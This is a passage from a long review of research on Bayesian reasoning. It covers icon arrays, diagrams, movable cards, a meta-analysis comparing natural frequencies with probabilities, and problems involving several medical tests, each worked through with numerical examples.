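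Some designers scatter the symbols at random, as Cosmides and Tooby did. Brase compared scattered and regular arrays in 2009 and found a 47.6% success rate with both, according to *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete, 2012). Other researchers warn that scattering makes proportions harder to judge and makes large ones look even larger. The two findings are compatible, because someone who counts the symbols does not have to judge a proportion by eye.

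Rare diseases are hard to draw as icon arrays because an array, like a frequency tree, needs a sample large enough to avoid fractions of people. The bowel-cancer problem needs 10,000 symbols. Micallef and colleagues drew the mammography problem as a grid of 25 by 40 circles, with a ruler along the edge to help people estimate how many there were. They chose circles because human figures clutter a large grid and not every population consists of people.

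### What other diagrams make visible

To solve the Disease X problem, a person needs to know how many ill people test positive (8) and how many people test positive in all (17). Diagrams differ in whether they show the 17 as a group and in how the solver gets numbers from the diagram.

| Diagram | The 8 | The 17 | How the solver gets the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | Symbols with both marks | All symbols with the mark for a positive test | Counts |
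| 2×2 table | One cell | A row total | Reads them |
| Tree | The end of one branch | Nowhere, because the 8 and the 9 are on separate branches | Reads the 8 and the 9, then adds |
| Venn or Euler circles | The overlap of two circles | One whole circle | Needs labels or text |
| Unit square | A rectangle with an area of .08 | Two rectangles with a joint area of .17 | Compares areas or multiplies their sides |

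A unit square has sides of length 1. The designer splits its width into two columns according to the base rate, here .10 and .90, and then splits each column's height according to the share who test positive, .80 in the first column and .10 in the second. The areas of the resulting rectangles are therefore the products in Bayes' rule.

A double tree fills the gap in the ordinary tree by adding a second, upside-down tree that splits the sample by test result first, so the 17 has its own place. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that people did better with double trees than with ordinary ones in one study, which nobody had yet repeated. In 2020, Karin Binder and colleagues introduced a net diagram, which combines the joint figures of a table with the conditional ones of a tree. It improved people's reasoning, but no more than 2×2 tables and double trees did.

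### Brase's experiments

In 2009 Brase tested several pictures on psychology students. They read a problem about an infection, again called Disease X but with different numbers. A person has 6 chances in 100 of being infected. The test is positive in 4 of those 6 chances and in 16 of the other 94. The students had to say how many chances out of 100 Michael had of testing positive, and in how many of those he would be infected. The correct answer is 4 out of 20.

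Brase used chances because people can read them either as counts or as one person's probability. Everyone read the same text, so any difference between the groups would come from the picture.

| Picture | Correct answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 96 |
| Circles | 34.7% | 98 |
| Circles with dots inside | 41.7% | 108 |
| Icon array | 48.4% | 95 |

The array's lead over plain text is 13 percentage points. If the picture made no difference, groups of this size would still differ by that much about 7 times in 100, so these figures alone are not strong evidence. The gap was wider in another of Brase's experiments, where 47.6% of participants solved the problem with icon arrays and 23.6% with circles, according to Sirota and colleagues.

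Brase concluded that icons help because they look like the separate objects people have always counted. But the pictures also differed in other ways. Micallef and colleagues point out that the array used human figures where the circles used dots, that the number of dots did not always match the text, and that the empty circles were not drawn to scale.

A further experiment by Brase in 2014 partly resolved this doubt. Brase and Hill report that realistic and abstract icons both improved performance, and that a diagram like a roulette wheel did about as well as circles. Participants who understood the chances as frequencies did better with every type of picture.

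Icon arrays have helped other people besides students. Tubau, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues list several favourable studies in *From reading numbers to seeing ratios*. In one of them, from 2013, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage found that pictures improved the diagnostic inferences of doctors and their patients.

Their list also includes a 2009 study by Mirta Galesic and colleagues that tested an easier skill. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, participants answered questions about how aspirin affects the risk of a stroke or heart attack, and about an invented drug. Icon arrays helped people with low numeracy. But to see what a drug does, a reader only has to compare the number of people harmed with and without it. The reader doesn't have to combine a false-alarm rate with a base rate or find a new group for the denominator. The result is a good reason to put icon arrays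 in a leaflet about aspirin, but it doesn't show that the same readers could work out what a positive test means.

### Pictures that added nothing

Micallef and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wanted a group more varied than students that would give the problems no more attention than people give to numbers in daily life. The participants worked on the mammography problem, the cab problem or a problem about choosing an economics course, all stated in natural frequencies. They saw the text alone or with one of six pictures: an icon array, two kinds of circle diagram, or one of three mixtures of circles and dots.

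None of the pictures had a measurable benefit, and people were much less accurate than in laboratory studies. In a second experiment with the mammography problem, adding a picture again helped little, even when the text referred to it. People did better with the picture when the researchers removed the numbers from the text. Micallef and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate by eye can come closer to the truth than a calculation that is likely to go wrong. Their explanation concerns how close answers come, so a researcher who accepted only the exact answer might have found no gain.

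Azam Khan and colleagues also tried several pictures with the mammography problem in 2015. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that only 20% of participants solved it and that the pictures did not reliably help. In a study mentioned in the same review, 89% of participants said they used the pictures, but some found them confusing and relied on the text, and others doubted that the drawings were accurate.

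These failures are not typical, since pictures raised success with natural frequencies from 24% to 47% in the pooled results that Fenwick and colleagues cite. Sirota and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures based on two experiments.

The first experiment gave Brase's problem to 318 people from Mechanical Turk. They saw either circles or a grid, filled with either dots or human figures, so the realism of the symbols could vary while the type of picture stayed the same. The second experiment gave 259 students in Slovakia the same numbers in wording that hid the groups. It replaced "4 of the 6 chances" with the chance of a positive result "if a person is infected", and asked for the chance that a man with a positive test was infected. Some students saw circles drawn on paper with small plastic people standing in them.

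| Picture | Clear wording | Wording that hid the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| Circles with dots | 40.6% | 23.9% |
| Circles with human figures | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| Circles with plastic people | – | 23.8% |
| Grid of dots | 41.3% | – |
| Grid of human figures | 35.4% | – |

Pictures raised the success rate from almost zero to about a quarter when the wording was obscure, but made no difference when it was clear. Sirota and colleagues conclude that a picture helps by showing how the groups fit together, and that it adds nothing when the text already shows this.

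Lifelike symbols had no advantage in either experiment. In the first, the results were about 3 times as likely if realism made no difference as if it did, and in the second, 13 times as likely. Combining the two experiments, Sirota and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct answer with more realistic symbols were about 0.9 times the odds with dots, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.3. A large benefit from realism is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

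This is weaker evidence against Brase's view than it may seem, because dots are as easy to count as people and Brase himself found that abstract icons worked. The real disagreement is about the top row of the table. Brase's students did better with an array even though their text was clear, but Sirota and colleagues could not replicate that result with the same text. Without a picture, their participants did better than Brase's (43.1% against 35.4%), and they worked on a screen instead of on paper. Brase and Hill argue that the 2014 results cast doubt on the failure to replicate.

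Clear wording also does not explain why the pictures failed to help Micallef's and Khan's participants. Few of them found the text easy, so the pictures should have had plenty to add.

### The picture without the text

Tubau and colleagues propose that people make mistakes because the text draws them towards the wrong numbers, even when a good picture is next to it. They therefore replaced the numbers in the text with the array. In their mammogram problem, 4 of 100 women have cancer, and 3 of those 4 test positive, as do 12 of the other 96. Of the 15 women who test positive, 3 have cancer, so the answer is 20%.

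In the first experiment, 140 psychology students in Barcelona worked on this problem and a similar one about high blood pressure, giving the probability that a friend was ill. With icon arrays, 77% of the answers were correct, against 11% with natural frequencies in text and 5% with percentages. This is one of the largest effects of a picture reported in the literature.

The form of the question explains part of it. In a small pilot study with the same material, Tubau and colleagues had asked how many of the women who test positive have cancer. In a second full experiment, with 116 students, they returned to the probability question but first asked how likely a woman is to test positive, whether or not she has cancer.

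| Question | Icon array | Natural frequencies in text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness, first experiment | 77% | 11% |
| Probability of illness, second experiment | 68% | 22% |
| How many of the positives are ill (pilot) | 71% | 41% |
| Probability of a positive test | 72% | 69% |

People who read the text did much better when the question named the group of women who test positive. People who used the array hardly needed this help, perhaps because they could see the group. The pilot had only 42 participants, but its 30-point gap is probably a better estimate of the effect of the picture itself than the 66-point gap.

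The bottom row is more revealing. To find the probability of a positive test, a solver adds 3 and 12 and answers 15 out of 100. To find the probability of cancer, the solver does the same addition and then uses the 15 as the denominator. Readers of the text did as well as users of the array on the first task but failed at the second, so addition was not their problem. Tubau and colleagues attribute this to the text presenting the 3 and the 12 as parts of larger groups, which makes it hard to see them as a whole. With an array, a solver can begin with the 15 positives as easily as with the 4 ill women.

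Students who used the array also changed the form of their answers more often, writing "1 of 5" instead of "3 of 15". Tubau and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had understood the ratio and had not just copied two numbers.

Pictures can still help when the text gives all the numbers, as the circles did for Sirota and colleagues' Slovak students. People also seem to use pictures and text for different purposes. In an eye-tracking study that Bancilhon and colleagues describe, Alvitta Ottley and colleagues found that people identified the relevant information more easily in a picture but got the numbers more easily from text.

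The best combination may depend on the reader. Bancilhon and colleagues gave people an array, a text or both, and measured their working memory. Participants with low working memory made fewer errors with the array alone than with the text alone, and found the task less frustrating when they had both. In earlier work by Ottley and colleagues, people with high spatial ability did better with the picture alone. So people may not need to hold numbers in mind when they have a picture, but may still need some skill in reading pictures.

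### When the data contradict what people believe

Understanding a picture can also make people more likely to doubt it. Tubau, Colomé and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023), in *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, gave 343 students data about colds. In each problem, 50 of 100 people catch a cold in winter. In one, 10 of these 50 have a certain habit, as do 30 of the other 50, so 10 of the 40 people with the habit catch a cold, or 25%. In the other, 15 of the people who catch a cold and 5 of those who don't have the habit, so the probability is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

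For half the students, eating oranges every day was linked to fewer colds and sleeping with the window open to more, which matched what nearly all of them had said they believed. For the other half, Tubau and colleagues swapped the habits, so that oranges seemed to cause colds.

Students who saw arrays gave the exact percentage 48% of the time, compared with 9% for those who read text. Beliefs had no reliable effect on these exact answers, but they did affect how far apart students placed the two probabilities, which should have differed by 50 points. With arrays, the average gap was 39 points when the data were believable and 23 when they were not. With text, beliefs did not affect the gap.

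Tubau and colleagues argue that people have to understand roughly what the data mean before they can notice that the data are implausible, so someone who picks a number out of the text won't notice. If this is right, a patient who understands an icon array may still reject what it shows.

The study provides little evidence about base rates because half the people in every problem catch a cold. The two groups are therefore the same size, as in the choir question.

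### Countable symbols or visible groups

Brase argues that icon arrays help because their symbols can be counted, while Sirota and colleagues argue that they help because they make groups visible. Since an array has both features, the best evidence comes from pictures that have only one.

Empty circles show the groups but contain nothing to count. They did not help Brase's students, who read text that described the groups well. They may have helped in a 2003 experiment by Steven Sloman and colleagues, where the text used probabilities. Micallef and colleagues report that 48% of 25 participants solved that problem with circles, compared with 20% of another 25 without them. Describing the groups more clearly in words helped about as much. The unit square also shows groups without countable symbols. In a 2019 study by Katharina Böcherer-Linder and Andreas Eichler, people did far worse with it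 than with an icon array.

People don't need something to count, since they did better with the 2×2 table, which has no symbols, than with the unit square. Solvers can get exact numbers from both the table and the icon array without multiplying. Probabilities can also work if the diagram has a labelled place for each one. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students double trees and net diagrams with all the figures filled in. The students solved 73% and 70% of the problems when the figures were probabilities, compared with 80% when they were natural frequencies.

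Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the right groups visible. Countable symbols matter when the picture has no numerals, because the solver must then count to get an exact answer. Fenwick and colleagues caution that many diagrams show the groups clearly and still leave most people with the wrong answer. Kunzelmann's students had an advantage over most people because they had studied medical tests and knew which group to look for.

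### Cards that people can move

A solver who does not see the right group in a picture might find it by sorting. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau tested this with packs of cards. In one of their problems, 12 of 20 pupils watch too much television, and 6 of these 12 wear glasses. Two of the other 8 pupils also wear glasses. The solver has to work out how many of the pupils with glasses watch too much television. The answer is 6 out of 8.

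The pack for this problem had 20 cards. Each card showed a television or a bicycle on one side and a child with or without glasses on the other. Someone could put all the cards showing a child with glasses in one pile, count 8 cards, turn them over and count 6 televisions. The researchers did not explain this or any other method.

| Text | Comparison group | Correct without movable cards | Correct with movable cards |
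|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Pencil and paper | 52% | 73% |
| Probabilities | Pencil and paper | 9% | 57% |
| Natural frequencies | A picture of the cards | 52% | 77% |

The two comparisons with pencil and paper had 90 participants each, and the one with a picture had 40. Everyone attempted three problems. With natural frequencies, people who had cards improved as they went along, while those without cards did not. Of those with cards, 84% solved the last problem.

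The cards changed the format as well as giving people something to move. They were a sample of 20 pupils with the base rate built in, so a participant could ignore the probabilities in the text and count. The jump from 9% to 57% therefore doesn't prove that people can reason with probabilities if they have objects to handle.

The cards also contained information that the text left out, such as what the other pupils did instead of watching television. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues checked whether this mattered by adding the missing figures to the text for a separate group of students, but it did not help. With natural frequencies, 28% of students solved the problem when the text included the extra figures and 41% when it didn't, a difference that could be chance. None of the 35 students given probabilities solved either version.

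Taking an active part in making the picture is not enough by itself. Cosmides and Tooby's students did best when they filled in the picture themselves, but in Brase's 2009 study 49% of those who drew on an array solved the problem, almost the same share as among those given a finished one. Watching an animation sort the figures may not be enough either, since the one that Pighin and colleagues tested in 2026 had no consistent benefit.

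Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues filmed 20 students using the cards. Successful solvers spent more of their time rearranging the cards, while unsuccessful ones spent more of it holding, pointing at or nudging them. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers chose recordings of successful students with high numeracy and unsuccessful students with low numeracy. Students who are good with numbers may rearrange cards because they already know which piles they need.

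The comparison with a picture, in the bottom row of the table, is the best test of movement itself, because both groups saw the same countable cards. The picture even placed cards of the same type near each other. Students who could move the cards still did better by 25 percentage points, and their questionnaire answers gave no sign that this was because they were more absorbed in the task. But the researchers had told the picture group to keep their hands still on the table and had given them no pen. These students could not touch the figures as they counted or write down a total, as people reading a leaflet at home can. These restrictions may account for some of the 25-point difference.

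## 2015 to 2018: pooled results, and why most people still fail

Success rates with natural frequencies vary widely, from almost zero in some of Sirota and colleagues' experiments to more than half in the card experiments, so no single study can show how much the format usually helps. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, to find out. It is reprinted as a chapter of Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Information* (2021).

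### What went into the pool

McDowell and Jacobs searched for papers published up to the end of 2015 and kept 35, with 9,611 participants. A study qualified only if it compared natural frequencies with probabilities. They used Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition of natural frequencies, joint counts from one natural sample, and grouped every normalised format with the probabilities, even when it used whole numbers. These rules exclude the well-known experiments by Cosmides and Tooby, whose counts were normalised, and by Micallef and colleagues, who gave all their participants natural frequencies.

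The pool contains 226 success rates, 111 for natural frequencies and 115 for probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs converted each rate into odds, the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and took the logarithm. Their model treats each result as a sum:

log odds of a correct answer = baseline for the format + effects of the study's features + a remainder specific to the study

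The model estimates the effect of each of twelve features, such as a picture or a short menu, separately for the two formats, and gives larger samples more weight. The baseline is a hypothetical study with none of these features, in which people who are neither university students nor professionals solve one standard problem without a picture. The model predicts 24% correct answers with natural frequencies (95% confidence interval 13% to 40%) and 4% with probabilities (1% to 14%).

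Few researchers have run a study like this. University students and professionals supplied 188 of the 226 results, and most success rates in the pool were higher than the baseline, with a median of 40% for natural frequencies and about 7% for probabilities. The 24% is therefore a forecast for the general public based largely on data from students.

### Twenty points, or seven times the odds

The baseline difference in success rates is 20 percentage points, and six times as many people succeed with natural frequencies. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with natural frequencies by the odds in the other format, is 7.1.

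The ratios make the effect sound larger than it is for most people. Out of 100 people, 76 still fail with natural frequencies, compared with 96 with probabilities, a reduction of only about a fifth. The ratio of six also depends on the share of people who succeed with probabilities, which is about 4% but not known precisely. If that share were really 1%, natural frequencies would produce 24 times as many correct answers, and if it were 14%, fewer than twice as many.

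The difference in percentage points has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show the starting level. When the problem includes a picture, the model predicts that 47% of people will answer correctly with natural frequencies and 26% with probabilities. The gap is still about 20 points, but people given natural frequencies are now less than twice as likely to succeed.

### An estimate for conditions like those of 1995

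The Salzburg experiment differed from the baseline study in that its participants were students who saw both formats and worked on 14 additional problems, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage checked their written working. McDowell and Jacobs write that readers can estimate the result for these conditions by adding the effects to the baseline.

| | Natural frequencies | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 4% |
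| Strict scoring | –2 | +1 |
| Students or professionals | +7 | +3 |
| Both formats | +13 | –1 |
| 14 additional problems | +14 | 0 |
| Sum | 56% | 7% |

The sum is unreliable because the table adds percentage points, while the model adds log odds. The row for additional problems also multiplies a rounded figure by 14. With probabilities, each additional problem raises success by less than half a point, which the table rounds to zero, so it shows no effect for 14 more problems. Adding the effects in log odds gives success rates of roughly 60% with natural frequencies and 25% with probabilities, an odds ratio of about 4. The table's 56% and 7% imply an odds ratio of 17. The students' actual success rates, 46% and 16%, give 4.5.

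The 24% and 4% are better estimates of how many patients would understand a leaflet on first reading. The higher figures are more relevant for students in a long session with plenty of practice, but the rates observed in Salzburg are safer to quote than 56% and 7%.

### What raises or lowers success

| Feature of the study | Natural frequencies | Probabilities | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24% | 4% | 7.1 |
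| Picture or diagram | 47% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Short menu | 36% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Students or professionals | 31% | 7% | 6.0 |
| Strict scoring | 22% | 5% | 4.7 |
| Counts followed by a question about a probability | 22% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Probabilities followed by a question about a count | 23% | 2% | 12.4 |
| Each person sees both formats | 37% | 3% | 16.2 |

Of the features in the table, only pictures had an effect reliably above zero in both formats, but the gain with natural frequencies could be anywhere from 2 to 45 points. "Picture" covers trees, 2×2 tables, circle diagrams and movable cards as well as icon arrays, so the estimate is not specific to icon arrays. It may also be too high, because Micallef's and Khan's studies, which found no reliable benefit from pictures, had no probability condition and so did not qualify.

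The figure of 26% for probabilities with a picture is especially doubtful. Some of the highest rates behind it, 70% to 81%, come from a gemstone problem that Yamagishi published in 2003. A machine keeps all clear stones, rejects all cracked ones, and keeps some of the blurred ones. The proportions are simple fractions such as a half or a third, and a wheel divided into segments shows how they fit together. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015), which used more typical problems, trees and tables raised success from 26% to 51% with natural frequencies, but only from 2% to 6% with probabilities. The gain with probabilities was larger among the medical students in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*. Replacing the text with a tree raised their success from 6% to 22% with probabilities and from 42% to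 60% with natural frequencies.

The short menu helped with natural frequencies as well as probabilities, although Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted that it would help only with probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs suggest that it helps by removing a tempting wrong number, the base rate, from the text. The estimated gain is 12 points, but the true effect could be zero or negative.

In the pooled results, the form of the question seems to matter little, whereas Cosmides and Tooby found that it mattered at least as much as the form of the text. But only 20 of the 226 results come from studies that gave counts and asked for a probability, and only 10 from studies that did the reverse. In the first group, the probability version kept its usual question, yet its estimate still changes from 4% to 6%, so other differences between the studies must be affecting the figures. An earlier analysis of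 30 papers by McDowell and Jacobs (2016), *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, even found the opposite pattern, with a smaller advantage for natural frequencies when the question also asked for a count. Cosmides and Tooby's result is better evidence because they changed only the question and assigned students to conditions.

With natural frequencies, the success rate was 64% among people paid for correct answers and 41% among unpaid volunteers, but only 12 results came from studies that paid in this way. In studies that compared natural frequencies with chances, the pooled success rates were 40% and 19%, respectively. This supports Brase's view that people reason better about groups than about one person's chances, even when the arithmetic is the same, but only weakly, because the interval for chances runs from 3% to 67%.

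### Variation between studies, and a dispute over medical tests

The twelve features leave most of the variation unexplained. About three-quarters of the remaining differences between results are larger than chance would produce. If the model is right, the true success rate in a new study of the baseline kind could easily be anywhere from 7% to 57% with natural frequencies, and from 1% to 15% with probabilities. Studies with unusually high success in one format also tended to have high success in the other (a correlation of .90), which suggests that some problems are easier than others and some groups of participants are more able.

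McDowell and Jacobs also checked whether journals had favoured striking results by plotting how far each study departed from the model's prediction against how precise it was. Without such bias, the plot should be symmetrical. It was slightly asymmetrical because two small studies had found unusually little benefit from natural frequencies and no equally small studies had found unusually much. Journals that favoured large effects would produce the opposite pattern. The pooled estimate may therefore be slightly too low.

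Researchers disagreed about how to describe an effect of this size. In 2016 Pighin and three colleagues, including Girotto and Gonzalez, who had devised the chances format, published *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results*. They found little benefit from natural frequencies. McDowell, Mirta Galesic and Gigerenzer replied in 2018 with *Natural frequencies do foster public understanding of medical tests*. The two groups differed largely over scoring and materials.

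Scoring can create a difference between formats. In the German physicians' bowel-cancer problem, accepting answers within five percentage points of the correct one would count low wrong answers, such as the base rate, as correct. These were more common with natural frequencies. The hit rate, which was more common with probabilities, would still be counted as wrong. A generous margin would therefore exaggerate the benefit of natural frequencies. Requiring the exact answer avoids this, but it also fails people who reason correctly and then make a mistake in the division. When Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney compared the two scoring rules in 2014, hardly anyone gave the exact answer.

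The meta-analysis cannot settle this part of the dispute. Strict scoring reduced the gap between the formats only from 20 points to 17, but "strict" meant that researchers required correct working as well as a correct answer. The "lenient" group combined studies that accepted answers within a margin with studies that required the exact number.

Materials matter at least as much, as Sirota and colleagues later showed by rewriting the text around the same counts. A good or poor result with one leaflet is therefore weak evidence about natural frequencies in general. The pooled estimate is compatible with both titles, since natural frequencies help about one more person in five find the answer, but three in four still do not find it.

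### Turning the counts back into percentages

Weber and colleagues looked for the reason in people's written working. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in natural frequencies and one in probabilities, and required them to write down their calculations. Each problem came with a tree diagram or a request to draw one. The natural-frequency problem asked for a "proportion", which students could give as a percentage or as a pair of counts.

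In one of the problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990. What proportion of the people with needle pricks are addicted? With the counts, the solution takes one line:

10 / (10 + 190) = 10/200 = 5%

A student who prefers percentages first turns 10 out of 100,000 into 0.01%, 10 out of 10 into 100%, and 190 out of 99,990 into 0.19%. This student now has a problem in the probability format and needs the full formula:

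(.0001 × 1) / (.0001 × 1 + .9999 × .0019) = .0001 / .0020 = 5%

The answer is the same, but there are more ways to get it wrong. If the student forgets to multiply by the base rates, which the original counts already included, the calculation becomes 100 / (100 + 0.19), or 99.8%.

About half the students (49%) calculated with probabilities when the problem gave them counts. Only 18% did the reverse.

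| Problem stated in | Student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |

Success depended much more on the format the students used than on the one they were given. About 70% of the failures on problems stated in counts came from students who had converted the counts to probabilities. Weber and colleagues found the same pattern in two groups of students, one of 114 and the other of 66.

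Weber and colleagues explain the conversions by a mental set, the habit of applying a familiar method when a simpler one would do. In a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins, people learned a roundabout way to measure out water with three jars, and most kept using it on later problems that had an easy solution. German schools teach probability mainly with percentages, so students may use them automatically. Weber and colleagues also suspect that some students do not regard counts as proper mathematics, but they did not interview anyone to check this.

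The students chose their own method, so the table does not prove that converting the counts caused the failures. Someone who sees that the answer is 10 out of 200 has no reason to convert the counts, while someone who is confused may fall back on a formula from school. But general mathematical ability does not seem to explain the choice. Students training for the most academic type of school solved 50% of the problems and the others 21%, yet both groups calculated with counts about a third of the time.

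The coding rule may also have widened the gap. When a solution mixed the two formats, Weber and colleagues classed it as a calculation with counts if the student had added two counts to get the denominator. Most people miss that step, so a student who took it was already close to the answer.

The 49% is probably higher than it would be in most experiments. A question that ends in "___ out of ___" gives people little reason to convert, and trees may remind German students of the probability trees in their textbooks. People who have had less mathematics at school may also not know a formula to use instead. Many of them must fail for other reasons, as Sirota's participants did when they could not tell from the text which calculation to do. Wording also made a difference in Regensburg, where 51% of students solved the heroin problem with natural frequencies but only 22% solved one about drunk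 drivers, whose question had a more complicated sentence structure.

### The story around the numbers

Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage examined whether other features of a problem affect people's answers. They combined the standard-menu data from Salzburg with a later study of managers and business students, for a total of 1,773 answers to 19 problems. When problems used probabilities or percentages, 16.9% of answers were Bayesian, compared with 38.5% when they used natural frequencies.

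People were more likely to find the correct answer when the base rate was high and less likely when the false-alarm rate was high. The size of the correct answer made no difference. Wrong answers also tended to be higher when the correct answer was higher. For every 10-point rise in the correct answer, they rose by about 5 points with natural frequencies and 3 points with probabilities.

Natural frequencies roughly halved the share of answers that gave the joint occurrence, from 12.1% to 6.2%, but people repeated the hit rate about as often in both formats (10.4% with probabilities and 11.7% with natural frequencies). Someone who reads that 8 of 10 ill people test positive can copy "8 out of 10" as easily as "80%".

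People also did worse when a problem was about one person, such as a woman with a positive mammogram, than when it was about the numbers themselves, such as how to divide the cost of defective soap containers between two factories. The difference was larger with probabilities. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage suggest that a focus on one person discourages people from imagining a group. If so, adding a sympathetic patient to make a leaflet more engaging may also make its numbers harder to use. But most effects of the story were only about five percentage points. Problems about something abnormal, such as a disease or a crime, usually also had low base rates, so the data cannot show whether the story or the numbers made them harder.

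### Building a mental picture of the groups

Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026), in *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, divide the task into several stages. A solver has to find the relevant numbers, form a mental picture of how the groups fit together, and connect that picture to the text and the formula. They predicted that a diagram with the same structure as the mental picture would help most. They therefore expected the unit square to do better than a 2×2 table, because the square's areas also show the size of each group.

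They tested this with 66 students of psychology or mathematics teaching in individual video calls. After a first problem without help, each student followed prompts to draw a 2×2 table and turn it into a unit square. A short video then used matching colours to link the table, the square and Bayes' formula. The students then worked on six problems, two with each aid. They could earn up to three points per problem, one each for the numerator, the denominator and the correct relation between them.

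On each pair of problems, worth six points, students averaged 5.46 with the table, 5.48 with the unit square and 4.28 with the formula. They also found the problems less demanding with either diagram than with the formula. Contrary to the prediction, the square had no advantage over the table, so showing group sizes as areas had no measurable benefit once students could see how the groups were divided.

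These scores are much higher than the pooled success rates, partly because students earned points for incomplete solutions and had just learned to draw both diagrams. The study also provides only indirect evidence about mental pictures. Sirock and colleagues had planned for the students to think aloud, but the students said too little to analyze. A student could have earned full marks by copying the right cells from the table without picturing the groups.

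## 2015 onward: several tests, several diseases and other questions

Almost all the experiments so far use one test, with a positive or a negative result, for one disease. In medical practice, a mammogram can also be unclear, a blood test can react to two diseases, and a positive screening result usually leads to a second test. In 1998 Dominic Massaro wrote that with two cues "a frequency algorithm will not work", because people might be unable to remember how often every combination of symptoms had occurred. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) tested this claim on medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

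### How the tree grows

In the Disease X problem, where 10 of 100 people are ill, the tree ends in four counts: 8 ill people who test positive, 2 ill people who test negative, 9 healthy people who test positive and 81 who test negative.

If the test can also give an unclear result, each group splits three ways and the tree ends in six counts. Suppose that of the 10 ill people, 8 test positive, 1 gets an unclear result and 1 tests negative, and that the figures for the 90 healthy people are 9, 9 and 72. A positive result still means illness in 8 out of 17 cases. An unclear result means illness in 1 out of 10 cases, which is the base rate, so the patient learns nothing from it. Although the tree is larger, each question needs only two counts.

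If the test reacts to two diseases, the first split has three branches. Suppose that 10 of 100 people have disease A, 5 have disease B and 85 have neither, and that 8, 4 and 8 people in these groups test positive. The chance of disease A after a positive test is then 8 out of 8 + 4 + 8, or 40%. The extra disease gives the solver one more number to add, whereas in the probability format it adds a third product to the denominator of Bayes' rule.

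A second test splits each of the tree's four end branches in two, giving 8 end counts. Three tests give 16 and n tests give 2ⁿ⁺¹, so 10 tests give 2,048 and 20 give more than 2 million. Hoffrage and colleagues share Massaro's worry about using this many tests. Nobody could remember so many numbers, and so few patients would share any one combination of results that the estimate for it would be unreliable.

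One remedy is to prune the tree to a few yes-or-no questions. Hoffrage and colleagues illustrate this with data on 89 patients with severe chest pain. The tree first classifies the 33 patients with a certain electrocardiogram pattern as high risk. Of the other 56, the 29 whose main symptom is not chest pain count as low risk. The last 27 count as high risk if they have at least one other symptom from a list (17 patients) and as low risk if they don't (10). All 15 patients who had a heart attack end up in the high-risk group, along with 35 who did not. However, the pruned tree gives a decision instead of a probability, and it may be less accurate for patients whose data were not used to build it.

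### Two positive tests, worked both ways

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) gives an example in which 10 of 1,000 people have a virus. Eight of these 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 who are not infected. The task is to find how likely it is that someone who takes the test twice and tests positive both times is infected.

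These counts describe only the first test, so the solver has to assume something about the second. The usual assumption is conditional independence. It means that an infected person who has tested positive once is no more likely than any other infected person to test positive next time, and that the same holds among the uninfected. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then stay the same for the second test, and the solver applies them to the people who are left:

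Infected and positive twice: 8 × 8/10 = 6.4, or about 6

Not infected and positive twice: 95 × 95/990 = 9.1, or about 9

Infected, given two positive tests: 6 out of 15 = 40%

The other method is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of infection start at 10 to 990, and each positive result multiplies them by the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate, here about 8, which is called the likelihood ratio:

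After one positive test: 80 to 990

After two positive tests: 640 to 990, or 640/(640 + 990) = 39%

Without rounding, both methods give 41%. Each further positive test takes one multiplication with odds but two with counts, and with counts the solver first has to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" back into rates.

Real tests often violate the independence assumption. Binder (2018), in *Förderung Bayesianischen Denkens*, a dissertation on teaching Bayesian reasoning, gives the example of chronic hepatitis B, which can cause a false positive HIV test. Someone with hepatitis B who has had one false positive is likely to get another from the same kind of test. In the extreme case, exactly the same people test positive every time, so the answer stays at 8 out of 103 after the second result. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that real results depend on each other, but their example repeats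 a single test, the case where independence is least plausible.

Counts have an advantage here if they come from patients who took both tests. A physician who had kept such counts would see any dependence between the tests, even without knowing the concept. But Binder found that the medical literature mostly gives rates for single tests. Anyone who builds a two-test tree from those rates has to assume independence to calculate the counts.

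### Medical students and complex problems

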